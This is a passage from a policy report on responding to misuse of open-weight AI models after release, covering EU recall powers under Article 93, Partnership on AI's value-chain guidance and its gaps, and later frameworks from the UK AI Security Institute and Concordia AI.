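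China might also gain more control over releases. On 16 October, its commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, some related to AI, to its export control list. Exporters had to start registering the affected technologies at once, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Registration covers licensing technology abroad, but it is unclear what counts as exporting an AI model or whether publishing weights would need approval. If it did, officials could stop a release before any copies existed. They might use that power for economic advantage as well as safety, because China has often used this list to control technologies that other countries depend on.

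### Whether the power is worth having

The best argument for Article 93 is that it can change what a developer does next. The Commission cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded, but it can make a developer close a hosted service in Europe or stop its own distribution of a model, and binding commitments can cover later releases. The threat of a recall may also encourage developers to test more carefully before release, when they can still keep the weights private.

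A regulator can also deal with several developers together. If three companies offer similar models, the Commission could evaluate all three and, if the evidence justified it, make the same request of each. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of one model's misuse goes through its developer's service and cooperating hosts, and that a recall stops 90% of this. If 60% of the blocked users switch to something else, the recall averts 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.40, or about 11%, of the harm. If similar requests to the other developers reduced switching to 30%, it would avert about 19%.

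The main objection to a recall is that copies remain, and law-abiding users are the most likely to delete theirs. Some of those users are defenders, such as Hugging Face's security team. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* argues that existing regulations cannot contain the risks of open weights after release. These are reasons to recall a model only when the benefit of limiting new access clearly outweighs the loss to defenders, and to give defenders time to find a replacement.

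Regulation could also discourage developers from looking for misuse, because a company that searches hubs and forums may find an incident it has to report, and the report may lead to an investigation. The duty to track serious incidents reduces this incentive for developers of models with systemic risk, but to enforce that duty, the Commission would have to show that a developer had failed to make a reasonable effort.

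A developer gains little by not looking for misuse if a hub or hosting company reports a harmful derivative to the AI Office. According to Mätzler, the Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on others' models. The Commission could further encourage developers to look by promising to treat prompt reporting as a reason to reduce a fine. It would have to make that promise before a serious case arose, because developers need to know how the Commission will treat their findings when they decide whether to search.

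## Partnership on AI's guidance for the whole value chain

The EU's power to recall a model applies to its provider, but once the weights are public, other organisations have to take most of the practical steps. Partnership on AI (PAI) has published voluntary guidance that divides these steps among them.

### From a workshop to 15 measures

Partnership on AI (PAI) first published guidance on releasing models in October 2023, after consulting more than 40 institutions. The guidance addressed only model providers, the organisations that train and release models. *Balancing Safety and Accessibility for Open Foundation Models* explains that this scope came to seem too narrow because the companies that host, adapt and build on a model each control something that its maker does not. On 11 April 2024, PAI and GitHub, a site where programmers share code and models, brought together 50 experts from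 industry, universities and civil society. They discussed how to reduce harm from open models without making the models less accessible, and which organisations were best placed to carry out each safeguard.

GitHub had a stake in how duties were divided, because hosts were likely to receive some of them. Its site held about 1.6 million AI projects, according to GitHub's *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI*. The company also wanted to explain open models to policymakers, who it thought were more familiar with firms that run a closed model from end to end.

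PAI published the results in July 2024 in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang. The paper divides the value chain into eight main groups, describes 15 measures, and names one or more groups as the primary actors for each measure. The last column of this table shows how many measures have each group as a primary actor, alone or with others.

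| Group | Examples | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and cloud providers | Nvidia, Google Cloud | 0 |
| Data providers | Common Crawl, LAION | 0 |
| Model providers | Meta, Stability AI | 12 |
| Model hubs and hosting services | Hugging Face, Civitai, GitHub | 5 |
| Model adapters, who fine-tune or optimise a model | The makers of Vicuna, a Llama derivative | 1 |
| Application developers | Midjourney | 6 |
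| Distribution platforms | Facebook, Apple's App Store | 0 |
| Users | Finance companies, chatbot users | 0 |

The scheme still relies heavily on the maker, mainly because ten of the 15 measures aim to prevent misuse and eight of those ten fall to the maker. These include filtering training data, testing the model, publishing a licence that bans harmful uses and releasing the weights in stages. Of the other five measures, two concern detection (monitoring for misuse and giving outsiders a way to report incidents) and only three concern the response.

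Adapters are primary actors for surprisingly few measures, given that they might remove a model's safeguards. Their only one is adding protections suited to their own use of the model. This may be realistic, since someone who deliberately makes a harmful derivative will not follow guidance, but many careless adapters might follow it.

### Who responds

Srikumar and colleagues assign enforcement to hosting services and application developers rather than the model's developer. When users break the rules, these companies can warn them, suspend or end their access, require changes to a project, make it harder to find in searches, or report severe cases to the authorities. This division makes sense for downloaded models, but enforcement depends on user accounts, so Srikumar and colleagues expect it to work better against people who upload models than against those who download them.

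It also fails when the application developer is the misuser. The operator of a nudify site counts as an application developer in this scheme, so the scheme relies on the operator to act against customers who use the service as advertised. App stores and social networks can act against the operator, and the guidance mentions that social networks can limit the spread of fake nude images. But none of the 15 measures lists these platforms as actors, and payment firms and domain registrars do not appear on the map.

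Partnership on AI gives makers and hosting services shared responsibility for decommissioning policies, with adapters in a supporting role. Each should decide in advance what would make it stop hosting a model, end support for it, or change its licence to limit or prohibit further use. Partnership on AI concedes that after release the original developers "will in effect be unable to decommission AI systems that others build" with the weights. A new licence would not help much either, for the same reasons that Llama's terms were so hard to enforce.

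Still, giving hosts a share of this duty is useful. When Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its page, mirrors remained on the same hub. A hub with its own criteria for when to stop hosting a model would also have had to decide whether to keep the mirrors.

The remaining response is for makers, hosts and application developers to publish regular transparency reports, which could give total usage figures, the number of violations they found and what they did about them. Where people download a model and run it themselves, Srikumar and colleagues think hosts, rather than makers, should consider publishing these reports. A hub can count the harmful files it removed, but it can't see what people did with copies they had already downloaded. Srikumar and colleagues say it is unclear how many people prefer a cloud version of a model to running it locally. Readers could learn a lot about misuse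 from the hosts' figures if most misusers rent a hosted version, but if most run the model locally, the figures could look reassuring while harm increased.

### One discovery on days 1, 7 and 90

Suppose a security company finds a derivative model, tuned to write ransomware, on a hub. It also has evidence that a gang has used the model against a clinic, and it tells the developer of the original model. The table applies the PAI measures to this case. The dates are invented because PAI's guidance doesn't give any.

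| Day | Who acts | What the measures ask them to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maker | Receive the report through its incident channel and look for similar misuse on public forums |
| 1 | Hub | Review the file under its moderation rules |
| 7 | Hub | Remove the file, suspend the uploader and perhaps report the case to the authorities |
| 7 | Hosting companies and application developers | End the access of customers who misused the derivative |
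| 7 | Maker | Decide whether its decommissioning policy requires it to withdraw the original model |
| 90 | All of them | Publish figures on the violations they found and how they responded |

This would be a reasonable plan if everybody carried it out, but the guidance does not specify what should trigger each step. For example, Srikumar and colleagues recommend that the maker have criteria for withdrawing a model but do not suggest any. A company could therefore act after a single confirmed attack or set a standard so high that it never had to act.

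Deadlines matter because people keep downloading the file while the hub decides. If they download it 200 times a day, there will be about 400 downloads if the hub removes it after two days and about 6,000 if it takes 30. The legal deadlines in Europe and some American states require certain developers to report an incident, but they do not require a hub to remove a file.

It is also unclear who would pay for testing, moderation and monitoring. The guidance repeatedly acknowledges that these take a lot of resources, but it mentions the need for new funding only for enforcing licences. In the ransomware case, the hub would have to pay someone to examine a technical file that earns it little or nothing. A large company could afford this, but a small hub might wait for someone else to prove the file was dangerous.

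Partnership on AI's guidance gives nobody a firm duty to warn the government. It lists reporting severe cases to the authorities as one option for hosts and application developers, but does not define "severe". This option does not extend to the model's maker, which may know the most about what the model can do. The guidance also suggests that companies contribute anonymised data to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. That could help researchers notice a pattern over several months, but it would not tell other clinics to install a patch this week. The guidance does not clearly cover a clinic that never used the model, even if it is the gang's next target.

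Sharing duties can also cause delays. Srikumar and colleagues cite studies suggesting that responsibilities can be overlooked in a complicated value chain, but they make three groups primary actors for incident reporting without choosing one to lead. In the ransomware case, the maker and the hub might each assume that the other had called the police.

### Defences outside the chain

Partnership on AI distinguishes deliberate misuse from recklessness, such as building a product without reading the model's safety instructions. Better documentation can help a reckless developer, but it can't deter a criminal. For deliberate misuse, Partnership on AI says governments and others may need to invest in public safety and in preparing society for attacks.

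PAI does not develop this idea into a measure. Biosecurity appears only in two side notes, as an example of public safety and of preparedness. One refers to security protocols at biological laboratories, but neither mentions screening DNA orders. None of the 15 measures covers patching vulnerable software either. The absence of DNA suppliers is understandable, because PAI set out to map the organisations that build and distribute AI. But a developer that relied on the map alone would leave out some of the most useful people to contact.

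Another side note compares open models to encrypted messaging. Critics feared that encryption would hide abuse, but it says studies have shown that companies can often reduce abuse without reading messages. It expresses hope that developers can likewise make open models safer without restricting access to them. The comparison is encouraging for misuse such as spam, where the pattern of messages can reveal the sender, but less so for cases like Anderegg's, which depended on Instagram being able to read his messages.

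### Agreement instead of tests

PAI describes its assignment of duties as an "initial workshop consensus". Nobody tested whether hosts that followed the guidance removed harmful models faster, or whether removing them reduced misuse. Srikumar and colleagues say the measures vary widely in effectiveness, and that licences in particular may have limited practical impact, but they do not rank the measures. The workshop was meant to answer two questions, one of which was which actors are best suited to which measures, and they list that question as still open.

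A consensus also depends on who took part. The guidance thanks 28 people by name, including several GitHub employees, Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn, and David Evan Harris, who later asked Runway why Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still available. None is listed as working for Hugging Face, Civitai, a police force, a payment firm or a DNA supplier, though some of the other participants may have worked for one.

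GitHub's involvement may have influenced the guidance on hosts. The authors consider having hosts review a model's documentation before anyone can download it, but warn that this would be difficult for projects that change often and could turn a neutral host into a publisher. These objections are fair, but they are also the ones a host would be expected to raise, and the authors do not weigh them against the harm a review might prevent.

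The scheme is still clearly better than guidance for makers alone. In many of the earlier cases, someone other than the maker took the step that worked. For example, Instagram reported Anderegg, and software companies fixed the tools that screen DNA orders. A maker can use the PAI map to decide whom to contact, and a journalist or victim can use it to ask a hub why it has not acted. The map also helps show where one company has several roles. Meta releases models, runs a chatbot and owns Facebook, so it could take several steps without waiting for anyone else.

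### The November 2024 checklist and what followed

The measures reappeared in November 2024, almost word for word, in a checklist for Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023). The checklist covers advanced models with publicly released weights, including specialised scientific and biological ones. The three responses are the same as in July, still without triggers or deadlines. Hosts no longer appear in the list of supporting actors for monitoring, although the text below the list still includes monitoring among their duties. This small change makes the duties less clear and looks like an editing mistake.

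Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* also exists as an interactive website. In July 2026, the website listed notifying "appropriate regulators and partners of critical incidents" as a minimum practice for makers of advanced open models. It also recommended that makers keep monitoring models they had retired. Neither instruction is in the November checklist, so a developer could follow the checklist without ever contacting a regulator. The website left makers to find or write the criteria for a critical incident, and said that responsibilities for reporting were "still emerging".

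The guidance is also dated. The website places a model in its highest category, "paradigm-shifting or frontier", if it meets any one of several conditions, one of which is that the provider lets the model carry out commands or act directly in the real world. That was unusual in 2023, but many coding assistants now do it routinely, so a literal reader might put many ordinary open-weight models in the highest category. PAI published two checklists for frontier models, one for restricted release and one for models kept inside a company, but neither explains what to do about a frontier model whose weights are already public.

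PAI does not appear to have revised its advice on responding to misuse of open models. In August 2026, the newest entry in *Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, its list of work on the subject, was from November 2024. It has instead checked how much companies disclose. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, published in April 2026, warns that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly favour private disclosure.

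Researchers Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 documents on 13 model providers, including Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Stability AI. According to Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*, they checked whether companies shared usage information, supported research on social effects, reported incidents and violations, and shared feedback from users. A few leading companies were working out what to disclose, but the others were slow to follow. The public had learned more about how people use AI, but the prevalence of harms and serious incidents remained unknown.

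These findings suggest that the transparency reports PAI asked for in 2024 have not yet provided the figures needed to judge the other responses. The review also assessed companies as model makers. The 13 companies did not include the hosts Hugging Face and Civitai, although PAI had suggested that hosts, rather than makers, should consider reporting on downloadable models.

### Two later attempts

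In August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published an overview of ways to manage open-weight models and referred readers to PAI and GitHub's work as a complement. It grouped the options by technique rather than by actor, and its own researchers rated them. The ratings are more useful than an unranked list, but the Institute calls them "best guesses", so they too rest on expert judgement.

The Institute considered filtering training data and giving auditors full access to a model two of the most important techniques. In a study with the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI, it found that filtering could be more than ten times as effective at resisting harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training. But developers have to filter the data before training, and audits are most useful before they decide whether to publish the weights.

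For a model that is already public, the Institute suggests halting downloads to slow its spread and offering a safer version to make the old one obsolete sooner. The safer version could attract people who want a better model for ordinary purposes, but probably not those who want the dangerous ability, as the response to Stable Diffusion 2.0 suggested.

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI came closer to defining a trigger with a framework (Tse et al.) that sorts models into three zones by risk. Under the framework, a developer can publish the weights of a green-zone model with basic precautions, but should restrict access to a yellow-zone model or release it in stages. The developer should suspend the release of a red-zone model, meaning one that has crossed a "red line" in a field such as cyberattacks or biological threats. A companion document defines these lines.

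A published model can also move into the red zone, for example if testers find a new ability. The authors then call for "ecosystem-level responses", but they do not define the term or say who should start them. Their section on what to do after release describes three kinds of measure:

- tracing a derivative to the model it came from;
- using watermarks and other labels to trace AI-generated content;
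- having distribution platforms and companies that deploy the model check their customers and monitor use.

None of these would stop someone who runs the model on a home computer. Elsewhere, Tse and colleagues mention emergency plans within companies, but they do not say who would run or pay for the shared early-warning systems they propose. They cite PAI for the list of actors and treat it as unresolved who is responsible when somebody modifies a model to do harm.

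To set risk thresholds, they consider where people will use a model, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do, then compare the resulting danger with society's ability to withstand it. After release, a developer can do little to reduce the danger, but other people can still strengthen society's defences by patching software or screening DNA orders. An ecosystem-level response could therefore mean improving defences until the model no longer belongs in the red zone. This conclusion follows fairly naturally from their method, though they do not draw it themselves.

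The zones would also be more convincing with a worked example. Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release but do not say which zone it was in, or what finding would have moved it into the red zone. Because the framework covers only general-purpose models near the frontier, it would not apply to Stable Diffusion 1.5 or to most of the image generators that nudify sites use.

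A developer could combine the two approaches before its next release, using red lines to decide when to act and the PAI map to decide whom to contact. It would have to add the missing details itself. For instance, it could agree with each large hub on a named contact, a 48-hour limit for deciding on a reported derivative, and a split of the testing costs. It could also choose a government agency to call, and publish the arrangement so that outsiders could check whether the developer had followed it.
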